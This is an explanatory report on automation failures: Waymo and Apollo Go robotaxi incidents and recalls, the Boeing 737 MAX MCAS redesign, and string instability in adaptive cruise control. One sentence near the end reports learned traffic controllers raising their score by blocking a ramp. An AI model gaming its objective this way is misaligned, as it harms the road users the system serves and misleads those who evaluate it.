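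Waymo's cars also had trouble with flooded roads. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed down and drove on. According to Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars on faster roads might slow for a flooded lane without stopping. Waymo gives no reason for this. Its engineers may have made the cars less likely to stop on fast roads because a stationary car there risks being hit from behind. That would be sensible almost everywhere, but it could lead a car to drive into deep water.

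Waymo applied an interim remedy on the day of the incident. It used weather controls and changes to the cars' maps to stop them from driving in further conditions where they were likely to meet a flooded fast road. The recall followed in May and covered 3,791 cars. NHTSA accepted the interim remedy but told Waymo to file an amended report with the final one.

Narrowing the operating conditions is quick because nobody has to understand the fault first, but it does require a good idea of where the fault will appear. Weather controls work to the extent that forecasts and maps identify the roads that will flood. The partial freeway restriction of 6 November also depended on knowing where lanes would be closed, and it failed within three days. Halting all freeway driving is more reliable because it doesn't require this knowledge, but it also prevents every freeway trip that would have gone well.

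In November 2026, Waymo issued another recall, this time over how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signals and something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The fault meant that a car that had stopped for an officer might not stay stopped. A human driver who loses sight of an officer behind a passing van assumes that the instruction still holds. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

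### The stop in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from another company stopped simultaneously in the streets of Wuhan, China, for reasons that are still unclear. They belonged to Apollo Go, the driverless taxi service of the technology company Baidu. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) reports that some passengers were stuck inside for up to 90 minutes, because the doors would not open or because they were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. A few of the cars were in light collisions, but no passengers were reported injured.

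Investigators' preliminary finding was a "system failure", which rules out few causes. Apollo Go had published no details by 9 April. Spooky points to a central management system that works alongside the computers in each car, so that one fault there could stop many cars together. That would make the stoppage a common-mode failure with a shared dependency. The timing supports this explanation, since more than 100 cars are unlikely to break down independently on one evening. The published account does not show whether a software update, a lost connection or an overloaded server triggered the failure, so the case cannot be attributed to either a change or a new setting.

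The aftermath was similar in part to San Francisco's. One passenger could not reach customer service at first, then called repeatedly and was told each time that a specialist was on the way. After 10:30 p.m. her rescue request was cancelled while she was still on an overpass among dump trucks. A service that can rescue a few stranded passengers at a time may not be able to rescue a hundred stranded at once by the same fault.

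### Permits tied to fleet size

After the San Francisco blackout, Phil Koopman and Missy Cummings, who had both criticised Waymo over school buses, proposed that robotaxi companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. According to Insurance Journal, the permits would ensure that a company can handle large-scale failures. Koopman argued that a company that mishandles a blackout should have to prove it can handle an earthquake, and that regulators who fail to demand this are "derelict". Cummings wanted federal rules for remote assistance, with a backup for catastrophic failures.

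Waymo did not reply directly to the proposal. In its statement about the blackout, it said that the confirmation procedure dated from early deployment and that it was now refining the procedure to match its current scale. This supports part of the critics' case, because a procedure that suited a small fleet had stayed in place until a large fleet overwhelmed it. The company and its critics differ over who should look for the next procedure that could fail this way, and whether that check should happen before the fleet grows.

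The queue example supports some kind of check, because a small fleet can run for years without reaching a limit that a larger one will reach. Fleet size is a rough measure of the danger, since the limit also depends on how many requests the staff can answer and how often the cars need help. In a blackout, 2,000 cars that seldom need help could be safer than 500 that often do. A permit that required a company to rehearse a citywide outage at its planned fleet size would test the limit more directly than a count of cars. Such a rehearsal would not have helped with closed lanes or flooded roads, where a single car can go wrong on its own. For those, a permit has to specify conditions, as California's freeway restriction does.

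California adopted regulations on 28 April 2026 that give emergency services more control over fleets. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) presents them as a comprehensive update. Emergency officials can now tell a company to make its cars leave or avoid an area within two minutes, and a company whose cars don't comply risks having its permit restricted or suspended, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Jeff Farrah, head of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, welcomed the rules as a "clear, workable path" to testing and deployment. In the December blackout, such an order could have kept more cars from entering the districts without power, but it would have done little to help cars already stuck behind one another.

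## How a Boeing 737 MAX control function was given more authority

Boeing's 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in May 2017, had a control function that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. In March 2016, a year before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the aircraft, Boeing allowed this function to act at lower speeds and to move a surface on the tail about four times as far. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after false readings from a single sensor on each flight repeatedly triggered the function. The crashes killed all 346 people on board.

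Boeing changed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that it worked in more conditions and acted more strongly. Its engineers reassessed the hazards after the change, but they kept their old assumptions about how pilots would respond and judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single one.

### A handling problem near the stall

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus aircraft and decided to put larger engines on the existing 737 rather than design a new airliner. The 737 sits too low to the ground for the new engines to fit in the old position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, explains that this changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack,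 the angle at which the oncoming air meets the wing. If that angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls.

The first problem arose in the wind-up turn, a test manoeuvre in which the pilot tightens a turn at high speed. As the pilot pulled the control column back, its resistance slackened, making it easy to pull too far. FAA rules require a smooth response. Boeing considered small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so the company turned to software.

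MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally adjust the stabiliser to trim the aircraft, so that it holds its attitude without a steady push or pull on the column. The stabiliser has a total range of 17.1 degrees, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the first crash by KNKT, the Indonesian transport safety committee. The original MCAS could move it by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were above set thresholds.

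In a wind-up turn, MCAS had to push the nose down while the pilot was pulling it up. The 737 already had switches that cut off any nose-down movement of the stabiliser when a pilot pulled the column back. Because this cutoff would have blocked MCAS, Boeing disabled it while MCAS was active. As a result, pilots lost the most natural way of stopping the stabiliser.

### The extension to low speed

Boeing's test pilots later found that the aircraft also handled poorly when it approached a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing revised MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling in a slow stall with the wings level. In such a stall, the aircraft is not turning hard, so its acceleration stays close to normal, and a function that required a high g-force would never have activated. KNKT does not list acceleration among the inputs to the version that Boeing delivered, which were angle of attack, airspeed,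 Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound), flap position, pitch rate and whether the aircraft was in the air.

The new version could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at low Mach numbers and up to 0.65 degrees at high ones. The stabiliser has to move further at low speed because the force from a tail surface grows roughly with the square of the airspeed. At half the speed, it has to move about four times as far for the same effect.

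The acceleration threshold had probably also protected against a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, whether or not anyone intended it to. In an ordinary climb, the g-force is near normal whatever that sensor reads, so a false reading alone should not have activated the original MCAS, but it could activate the version without the threshold.

The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on either side of the nose, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them. The vanes are exposed to birds and ground equipment. The House committee cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment.

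### One faulty sensor and repeated commands

MCAS acted only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle of attack was above a threshold. When the aircraft really was approaching a stall, MCAS pushed the nose down, the angle of attack fell, and MCAS returned the stabiliser to its earlier position. This feedback loop depends on the sensor registering the lower angle. A broken sensor can keep reporting a high angle even after MCAS has pushed the nose down.

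Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. Doing so also reset MCAS, so it issued another nose-down command if the reading was still high five seconds later. According to KNKT, the designers assumed that pilots would use the switches to return the aircraft completely to neutral trim.

The effect of a partial correction is easy to calculate. Suppose that the stabiliser starts at 5 on the cockpit scale, where each unit is one degree and 0 is the most nose-down position. Each activation moves it 2.5 degrees, and the pilots then take back *r* degrees before the next one:

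position after activation *n* = 5 − 2.5*n* + *r*(*n* − 1)

The position cannot go below 0, where the stabiliser reaches the end of its travel.

| Activation | Pilots take back 2.5° | Pilots take back 2° | Pilots take back 1° | Pilots only tap the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
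| 6 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the pilots restore neutral trim after each activation, the sixth activation is no worse than the first. But if they reverse only four-fifths of each movement, which might feel like an adequate correction at the time, the stabiliser reaches its limit on the sixth activation. Before the first crash, MCAS activated more than 20 times in roughly six minutes, an average of at least once every 18 seconds. At that rate, the sixth activation comes about a minute and a half after the first.

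In a real flight the steps vary, because pilots can interrupt a command partway and the commands become smaller as the Mach number rises. Smaller commands are not necessarily less dangerous, because an aircraft with its nose down gains speed, and a stabiliser that is already out of position exerts about twice the force if the airspeed rises by 40%.

Simulator tests for the Indonesian investigation gave a result close to the one in the last column of the table. The House committee reports that the control column became too heavy to move after two activations if the pilot did not counteract them.

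### Why the hazard analysis missed it

Boeing first assessed the hazards of MCAS in a flight simulator in late 2012. Its engineers simulated an uncommanded stabiliser movement of 0.6 degrees, watched how pilots coped, and rated the failure "major". Worse failures are rated "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and a catastrophic failure is expected to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. The "major" rating did not require Boeing to use more than one sensor.

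After the 2016 extension, the engineers tested the full 2.5 degrees at low speed in the simulator and rated it only "minor". They kept the overall rating at "major" because they still considered the high-speed case more severe, and the limit there had risen only from 0.6 to 0.65 degrees. This reasoning was sound enough for a single activation, since pilots in the simulator could recover with the column alone.

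In the assessment, the engineers moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating a fault that could cause the movement. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and produces warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots in the accidents therefore had to work out which of several warnings to address first, a task the assessment had not included.

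The second gap concerned repeated activation. On 13 June 2016 a test pilot found that MCAS was countering his attempts to trim the aircraft. An engineer asked whether this was a safety issue, and a colleague answered that he did not think so, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". At a meeting on 22 June, the participants concluded that a false high reading did not require a redesign. Boeing later told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single activation, a judgement that is true only in the first column of the table.

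The design also relied on pilots reacting quickly. Boeing assumed that they would recognise an unwanted activation as a runaway stabiliser, a fault in which the trim motor keeps running, and respond within about four seconds. The standard remedy is to cut power to the motor with two switches between the seats. But MCAS paused whenever the pilots trimmed, so the motor did not run continuously as it would in a runaway. Boeing also had evidence that pilots could take longer to respond. In a 2012 simulator test of a runaway during a wind-up turn, one pilot reacted in about four seconds with help from his colleague, while another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". Passenger flights do not include wind-up turns, so the test does not translate directly to the accidents, but it showed that a delay of a few seconds could be critical. Boeing cited the result in six internal documents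 between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no sign that the company had shared it with the FAA.

Little evidence supported the four-second figure. According to the House committee, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), an assessment by experts from the FAA, NASA and other countries' aviation authorities, found no studies that supported the FAA's guidance on pilots' reaction times.

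In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 another asked what would happen if an angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and a colleague incorrectly replied that MCAS "shuts down immediately".

### Documents that described the earlier version

Certifying an aircraft as a whole can catch unexpected interactions between its parts only if the regulator has an accurate description of what the parts do. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans and some supporting documents, such as the preliminary safety assessment, to describe the extension of MCAS to low speeds.

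On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the MCAS redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. He wrote that MCAS only operated "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA official who approved the request did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether the technical pilot did.

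Boeing had a commercial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous, because it wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013 a group of its employees warned that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact", and proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing trim system. One consequence was that the hazard analysis relied on pilots to correct a failure of a function most of them had never heard of.

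Boeing denies hiding anything. It told the House committee that it had informed the FAA of the wider operating range "on numerous occasions", and that FAA staff had seen the new version working during certification flights. This can be true even if the FAA did not understand what it was told. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the information was fragmented and went to disconnected groups. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing, whose employees did much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the reviewers found "undue pressures" on some of those employees.

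Boeing's own chief project engineer for the aircraft, Michael Teal, told the committee's staff that when he approved MCAS he did not know that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

### The two accidents

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after it left Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had been showing airspeed and altitude faults for several days. On 28 October, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor, but the new one read about 21 degrees too high. The required installation test should have revealed the error. KNKT could not confirm that the engineer had carried out the test successfully, and found that the photographs he gave as proof were of a different aircraft.

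MCAS activated on the next flight, that evening. The crew cut the power to the stabiliser motor and reached Jakarta safely. They reported the disagreeing instruments but not the stick shaker or their use of the cutoff switches, and the airline treated the matter as routine.

The following morning, a new crew faced the same fault. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the captain kept control for several minutes by trimming the nose up after each activation. If each activation had moved the stabiliser the full 2.5 degrees, the total would have been at least 50 degrees, about three times the stabiliser's entire range, so he must have reversed nearly all of the movement. He then handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed too little, and MCAS pushed the aircraft into a dive.

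A warning that the two sensors disagreed could have helped. Boeing had meant it to be standard, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional display, which about 20% of airlines had bought. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and scheduled a fix for 2020.

After the crash, Boeing issued a bulletin for pilots on 6 November 2018 and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Neither document mentioned MCAS. Boeing described the function to airlines on 10 November, and the aircraft stayed in service. On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after it left Addis Ababa with 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after every other aviation authority had.

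The investigators agree on the basic mechanism but weigh the causes differently. KNKT named nine contributing factors, which Euronews (2019) summarised as a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. KNKT also criticised the crew's coordination, while noting that nobody had told them about MCAS. The House committee focused its blame on Boeing's design and management and on the FAA's oversight, partly because it had set out to investigate design and certification.

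In their final report, Ethiopian investigators concluded that the probable cause was repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS due to a false angle-of-attack reading (quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, 2023). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) objected that the report paid too little attention to human performance. When Ethiopia left these comments out, the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself.

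The safe landing on 28 October shows that crew action mattered and that a crew could survive the fault, but it does not vindicate Boeing's hazard analysis. According to the House committee, the NTSB compared that flight with the two later accident flights and found that the pilots responded differently on all three, and never as Boeing had assumed. A safety assessment has to hold for the range of crews that will fly the aircraft, and Boeing's did not hold for any crew known to have faced the fault.

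### The redesign and the return to service

The US Air Force's KC-46 tanker, also made by Boeing, already had a version of MCAS with safeguards that the 737 MAX lacked. The redesign made the 737 MAX's version more like the tanker's. The table is based on the House committee's description of the tanker and Boeing's account of the new software.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX at the time of the accidents | 737 MAX after the redesign |
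|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors in use | At least two | One | Two, which must agree |
| Response to a persistent false reading | One command | Repeated commands | At most one command |
| Effect of pulling the column back | Turns MCAS off | Does not stop MCAS | Can always override MCAS |

On Lion Air flight 610, the first change alone would probably have been enough, because the two sensors differed by about 21 degrees. That change would not help if both sensors failed in the same way, for example if ice jammed them at the same angle. The other two changes would then limit the function to a single push that the pilots could overcome with the control column.

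In a preliminary review, the FAA (2020) listed MCAS's reliance on one sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues Boeing had to resolve. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25* counts seven issues in the FAA's final review, only three of which concerned MCAS alone. The long grounding gave the FAA time to examine other parts of the aircraft too.

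The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Before an aircraft could carry passengers again, the FAA (2020) directive required its operator to update the cockpit display software, reroute wiring to the stabiliser's trim system, test the angle-of-attack sensors and make a check flight. The FAA also adopted new crew procedures and stricter rules about flying with certain equipment out of order. For aircraft built during the grounding, it kept responsibility for final inspections instead of delegating them to Boeing.

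Airlines also had to train their pilots on MCAS. The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020) notes that the training included practising MCAS failures in a flight simulator, the kind of training Boeing had set out to avoid.

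## Adaptive cruise control and traffic waves

MCAS endangered the aircraft that carried it, whereas an adaptive cruise control can do everything its owner expects and still cause trouble several cars further back. It holds a car at a chosen speed on an open road and, behind slower traffic, at a chosen gap from the car ahead. A gentle response makes the ride comfortable, but in a line of such cars, each may slow down slightly more than the one in front, until light braking at the head of the line becomes a jam at the tail.

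Human drivers cause these jams too. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025), a review of the research, describes an experiment in which 22 people drove around a circular track with no obstacles and a stop-and-go wave still formed. Many researchers expected adaptive cruise control to help. In one simulation that the review cites, congestion almost disappeared when 20% of cars had a suitable controller, but tests of cars on sale gave a very different result.

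### How a disturbance grows along a line of cars

The controller typically uses a radar to measure the gap to the car ahead and how fast it is changing. A common model of what it does next is:

acceleration = *k*₁ × (gap − standstill gap − *h* × own speed) + *k*₂ × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

Here *h* is the time gap in seconds, *k*₁ sets how strongly the car corrects a wrong gap, and *k*₂ sets how strongly it matches the speed of the car ahead. Small values of *k*₁ and *k*₂ give a gentle ride.

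Suppose the car ahead slows by 6 mph (2.7 metres per second) and the follower copies the change two seconds late. The follower is then 5.4 metres closer than before. A controller that keeps a constant distance has to regain all 5.4 metres, which it can do only by driving slower than the car ahead for a while. The next car back therefore has to respond to a larger drop in speed than the first follower did.

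If the gap depends on speed, the follower needs less room once it has slowed down. With a time gap of 2.2 seconds, the required gap shrinks by 5.9 metres, so the follower has no distance to recover. With a time gap of 0.8 seconds, it shrinks by only 2.2 metres, and the follower still has to recover 3.2 metres. According to Korbmacher and colleagues, 0.8 and 2.2 seconds are the ends of the range of time gaps in the international standard for these systems.

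Engineers treat a disturbance as a mixture of slow and fast regular swings in speed. A line of cars is string stable if, at every frequency, each car's swing is no larger than that of the car ahead. A controller can fail this test and still settle perfectly behind a car driving at a steady speed, so the car's owner may never notice a fault.

The ratio multiplies from car to car:

| Ratio per car | After 7 cars | After 20 cars | A 2 mph swing after 20 cars |
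|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.7 mph |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 mph |
| 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.49 | 3 mph |
| 1.10 | 1.95 | 6.7 | 13 mph |

At a ratio of 1.1, the first follower slows by 2.2 mph when its leader slows by 2 mph, a difference nobody in the car would feel. Twenty cars back, the drop in speed is nearly seven times the original. On a real road, the growth stops when a car comes to a standstill, if not before.

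### Why keeping a constant distance fails

If cars keep a constant distance, better tuning cannot stop disturbances from growing as they pass from car to car. Seiler, Pant and Hedrick proved this in *Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings* (2004) for identical cars that measure only the distance to the car ahead and use the same linear controller, meaning one whose response doubles when the error doubles.

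At each frequency, let *L* be the combined effect of the controller and the car, so that a spacing error multiplied by *L* gives the resulting change in the car's position. For any car behind the first follower:

1. position of this car = *L* × its own error
2. its own error = position of car ahead − position of this car = *L* × error of car ahead − *L* × its own error
3. its own error = *L*/(1 + *L*) × error of car ahead

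Each car therefore multiplies the spacing error by *T* = *L*/(1 + *L*). *L* contains two integrators, because the controller sets the acceleration, which accumulates into speed, which accumulates into position. These integrators make *L* very large for very slow disturbances, so *T* is almost exactly 1 and each car copies the one ahead. For very fast disturbances, *T* is close to 0, because a heavy car cannot move back and forth several times a second.

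In between, *T* has to satisfy a theorem that Seiler and colleagues adapt from earlier work by Middleton and Goodwin. If *ω* is the frequency in radians per second, then for any stable controller:

∫ (ln|*T*| / *ω*²) d*ω* ≥ 0, taken over all frequencies from zero to infinity

The logarithm is negative at frequencies where the cars damp a disturbance and positive where they amplify it. Since it is negative at high frequencies, it has to be positive at some other frequencies. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place makes it rise in another.

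The division by *ω*² gives slow disturbances more weight. Suppose an idealised controller halves every swing faster than 2 radians per second (about one swing every three seconds), and all the compensating amplification falls between 0.5 and 1 radian per second. The damping contributes ln(0.5) × 1/2, or about −0.35, to the integral. The amplified band has a weight of 1/0.5 − 1/1 = 1, so ln|*T*| must average at least 0.35 there, and each car amplifies those swings by a factor of about 1.4.

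In Seiler and colleagues' own, milder example, the controller amplifies swings that repeat about every seven seconds by a factor of up to 1.21 per car. They simulated six cars, five metres apart, accelerating from rest to 20 metres per second, and the cars furthest from the leader had the largest spacing errors. They warn that in a longer line, the rear cars may reach the limits of their engines and brakes, or collide.

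*Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003) describes a related trade-off within a single feedback loop. Its integral measures how much of an outside disturbance remains after the controller has acted, and for a stable system it is always zero. Stein calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but not eliminate it. He was particularly worried about automated design tools because they let an engineer improve performance in one frequency range without checking where the dirt has gone.

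### The cost of a longer gap

The theorem does not apply to a gap that grows with speed, because the controller then also uses the car's own speed over the road. Klinge and Middleton (2009), in *Time Headway Requirements for String Stability of Homogeneous Linear Unidirectionally Connected Systems*, show that a time gap *h* divides the amplification at frequency *ω* by √(1 + *h*²*ω*²). The line can be string stable only if *h* is at least √(|*T*|² − 1)/*ω* at every frequency where |*T*| exceeds 1.

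For the controller in Seiler and colleagues' example, a time gap of 0.73 seconds would cancel the amplification at the frequency where it is strongest. Slower swings need a longer gap because a speed-dependent gap dampens them less, so preventing amplification at every frequency takes at least about 1.4 seconds. Klinge and Middleton's two worked examples need 1.41 and 1.47 seconds.

Middleton and Braslavsky (2010) find in *String Instability in Classes of Linear Time Invariant Formation Control* that shorter gaps only slow the growth. Mixing different cars does not cure the instability, within reasonable limits on how the cars perform. Information from further ahead helps, but does not cure the instability if its range is limited. In their examples with a constant distance between cars, a car that tracks only the car in front amplifies the worst swings by about 11%, and one that tracks two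 cars ahead amplifies them by about 4%. After 20 cars, the swings grow by a factor of 7.6 in the first case and 2 in the second.

Longer gaps leave room for fewer cars. The table shows how many cars an hour one lane could carry at 30 metres per second (67 mph), if each car is five metres long and the speed-dependent gaps include a three-metre standstill gap.

| Gap | Distance between cars | Cars per hour |
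|---|---|---|
| Constant 5 metres | 5 m | 10,800 |
| 0.6 seconds | 21 m | 4,150 |
| 0.8 seconds | 27 m | 3,380 |
| 1.4 seconds | 45 m | 2,160 |
| 2.2 seconds | 69 m | 1,460 |

Increasing the gap between cars from 0.8 to 1.4 seconds reduces a lane's theoretical capacity by more than a third. The practical loss is smaller, because a lane with short gaps reaches its full capacity only when traffic flows smoothly, and short gaps make traffic waves grow.

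Cars that exchange data by radio can keep short gaps and remain stable. In one field test described by Korbmacher and colleagues, a radio link cut the gap to 0.6 seconds, from the usual 1.1 to 2.2. In another, four cars amplified disturbances with ordinary adaptive cruise control and damped them when connected. *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a maximum of about 4,000 cars an hour per lane if every car is connected, close to the table's figure for a 0.6-second gap. The gap still has a lower limit. In simulations of aggressive driving, *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) found that a connected controller was string unstable at 0.2 seconds and stable above 0.4. The main obstacle is that a car's radio doesn't help unless the cars around it have one too.

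### Tests of cars on sale

Carmakers do not publish their control software, so researchers have to infer how it works from how the cars drive. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. A lead car drove set speed patterns, such as alternating between 55 and 49 mph or dipping by up to 20 mph for five seconds, while the test car followed it under adaptive cruise control. GPS receivers recorded both cars over more than 1,200 miles of driving. The researchers then found the values of *k*₁, *k*₂, *h* and the sensor delay that best reproduced each car's behaviour, and checked the fitted model for string stability. All seven cars failed at both the shortest and the longest gap settings.

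The result was not close. If the sensor delay is left out, the general condition in Korbmacher and colleagues' review requires *k*₁*h*² + 2*k*₂*h* to be at least 2. The fitted values for the seven cars give results between 0.3 and 0.9. The full-size sedan that Gunter and colleagues call Vehicle A shows why choosing a longer gap did not help much:

| Vehicle A | *h* (seconds) | *k*₁ | *k*₂ | *k*₁*h*² + 2*k*₂*h* |
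|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest setting | 0.82 | 0.052 | 0.338 | 0.59 |
| Longest setting | 2.05 | 0.012 | 0.167 | 0.74 |
| Longest gap with the shortest setting's response (hypothetical) | 2.05 | 0.052 | 0.338 | 1.61 |

At the longest setting the car also responds more gently, which cancels most of the benefit of the extra distance. The sensor delay makes the swings grow more, as it did with the thermostat. At the shortest setting, the fitted model amplifies the worst swings by about 13% per car without a delay and by about 28% with the fitted delay of 0.95 seconds.

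Gunter and colleagues then put seven copies of Vehicle A in a line, at the shortest following setting, behind a lead car that slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one ahead. The seventh fell below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its cruise control works, and the system returned control to the driver. The 6 mph drop in speed had grown to 25 mph, an average increase of 23% per car. The fitted model had predicted a drop of only 21 mph, so the models may understate the problem. However, the researchers tested only Vehicle A in a line, and their conclusions about the other six vehicles are based solely on the fitted models.

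A car is string unstable if it amplifies disturbances at even one frequency, so it may still damp others. An earlier study, *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019), found a 2015 luxury electric car string unstable, but in simulations moderately long lines of these cars still damped some disturbances.

Other groups have found the same instability. Korbmacher and colleagues cite a test in Sweden of five cars from four manufacturers, which measured reaction times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds, and a test of ten cars in Hungary. In another study, on public roads, lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable to maintain safely. The evidence on whether longer gaps help is mixed. An analysis of several experiments found that longer time gaps promoted string stability, but Gunter and colleagues' cars were string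 unstable even at their longest setting. Vehicle A's disturbances did grow more slowly at that setting.

Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the instability to manufacturers' preference for comfort and smooth driving, which leads to slow responses. This is an inference, because the software is secret, but manufacturers have little reason to choose otherwise, since the buyer notices whenever the car brakes firmly, while the problems caused by a gentle response affect drivers further back. The researchers who ran the Hungarian test proposed functional requirements for string stability, which would take the choice away from manufacturers.

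How much harm this does depends on how the system compares with human drivers, who also amplify disturbances. Gunter and colleagues left that comparison to later research and cautioned that the commercial systems might be better than people. Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that the systems often do worse. The harm also depends on how many cars have the system. If equipped cars are scattered at random, an unbroken run of them averages 1.25 cars when they make up 20% of traffic and ten cars when they make up 90%. A run of ten is longer than the line in which Vehicle A's cruise control switched off.

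The latest tests of unmodified production cars in the April 2025 review date from 2021, so they provide little evidence about models sold in 2025 and 2026. Papers have proposed better designs. *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees* (2026), for example, describes one that uses a constant time gap.

### Cars that damp waves

A car can also smooth the traffic behind it if its controller is designed for a different goal. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) put 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circular track and told the drivers to close any gap that opened. Waves appeared in every run. The researchers then changed how one car drove.

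In the first experiment, that car used a controller called FollowerStopper, which holds a steady speed close to the traffic's average when it is safe. When the car ahead accelerates away, FollowerStopper lets the gap grow, and when the car ahead brakes, it lets the gap shrink instead of braking. An ordinary adaptive cruise control varies the car's speed to maintain the gap.

| All cars, first experiment | Wave present, no control | Best period with control | After control ended |
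|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in speed (standard deviation, m/s) | 3.31 | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| Fuel (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 | 14.1 | 17.4 |
| Hard braking (events per car per km) | 8.58 | 0.12 | 2.95 |
| Cars per hour | 1,827 | 2,085 | 2,133 |

The wave faded under control and returned afterwards, which is good evidence that the one controlled car damped it. The 14% rise in cars per hour is less convincing because the number was even higher after control ended, perhaps because the drivers had got used to the track. In another experiment, a controller that estimated the average speed itself cut the variation in speed by 55%, but the number of cars per hour fell slightly. A trained human driver who held a steady speed also damped the wave, so the benefit comes from the style of driving and does not require automation.

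FollowerStopper was sensitive to its target speed. At 7.5 metres per second, the car matched the traffic's speed almost exactly. When the researchers raised the target to 8, it kept catching up with the car ahead and having to slow down, and the wave came back.

On a freeway, unlike on a track, other drivers can change lanes into the gap that a wave-damping car leaves open. A group of universities called the CIRCLES Consortium tested wave damping in real traffic in November 2022. Over five days, it sent 100 cars into the morning commute on Interstate 24 near Nashville, according to INFORMS (2023), a professional society for operations research. The cars were Nissan Rogues, Toyota RAV4s and Cadillac XT5s, with algorithms that overrode their usual cruise control. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* (2025) describes a system that combined speed-planning algorithms with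 a controller in each car. Some cars accepted direct requests for acceleration or engine torque, while others only let the algorithm change the cruise control's settings.

Cameras along the road recorded every vehicle, including those outside the experiment. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) found from these recordings that a single car in one of the four lanes reduced oscillations over time and differences in speed between vehicles. Korbmacher and colleagues report that a controller trained by reinforcement learning also improved the flow when the fleet used it, though they give no figure. In other cases, learned traffic controllers have raised their score by blocking a ramp. The effect of a whole fleet on an open road is difficult to measure because researchers cannot rerun the same morning's traffic without the fleet.

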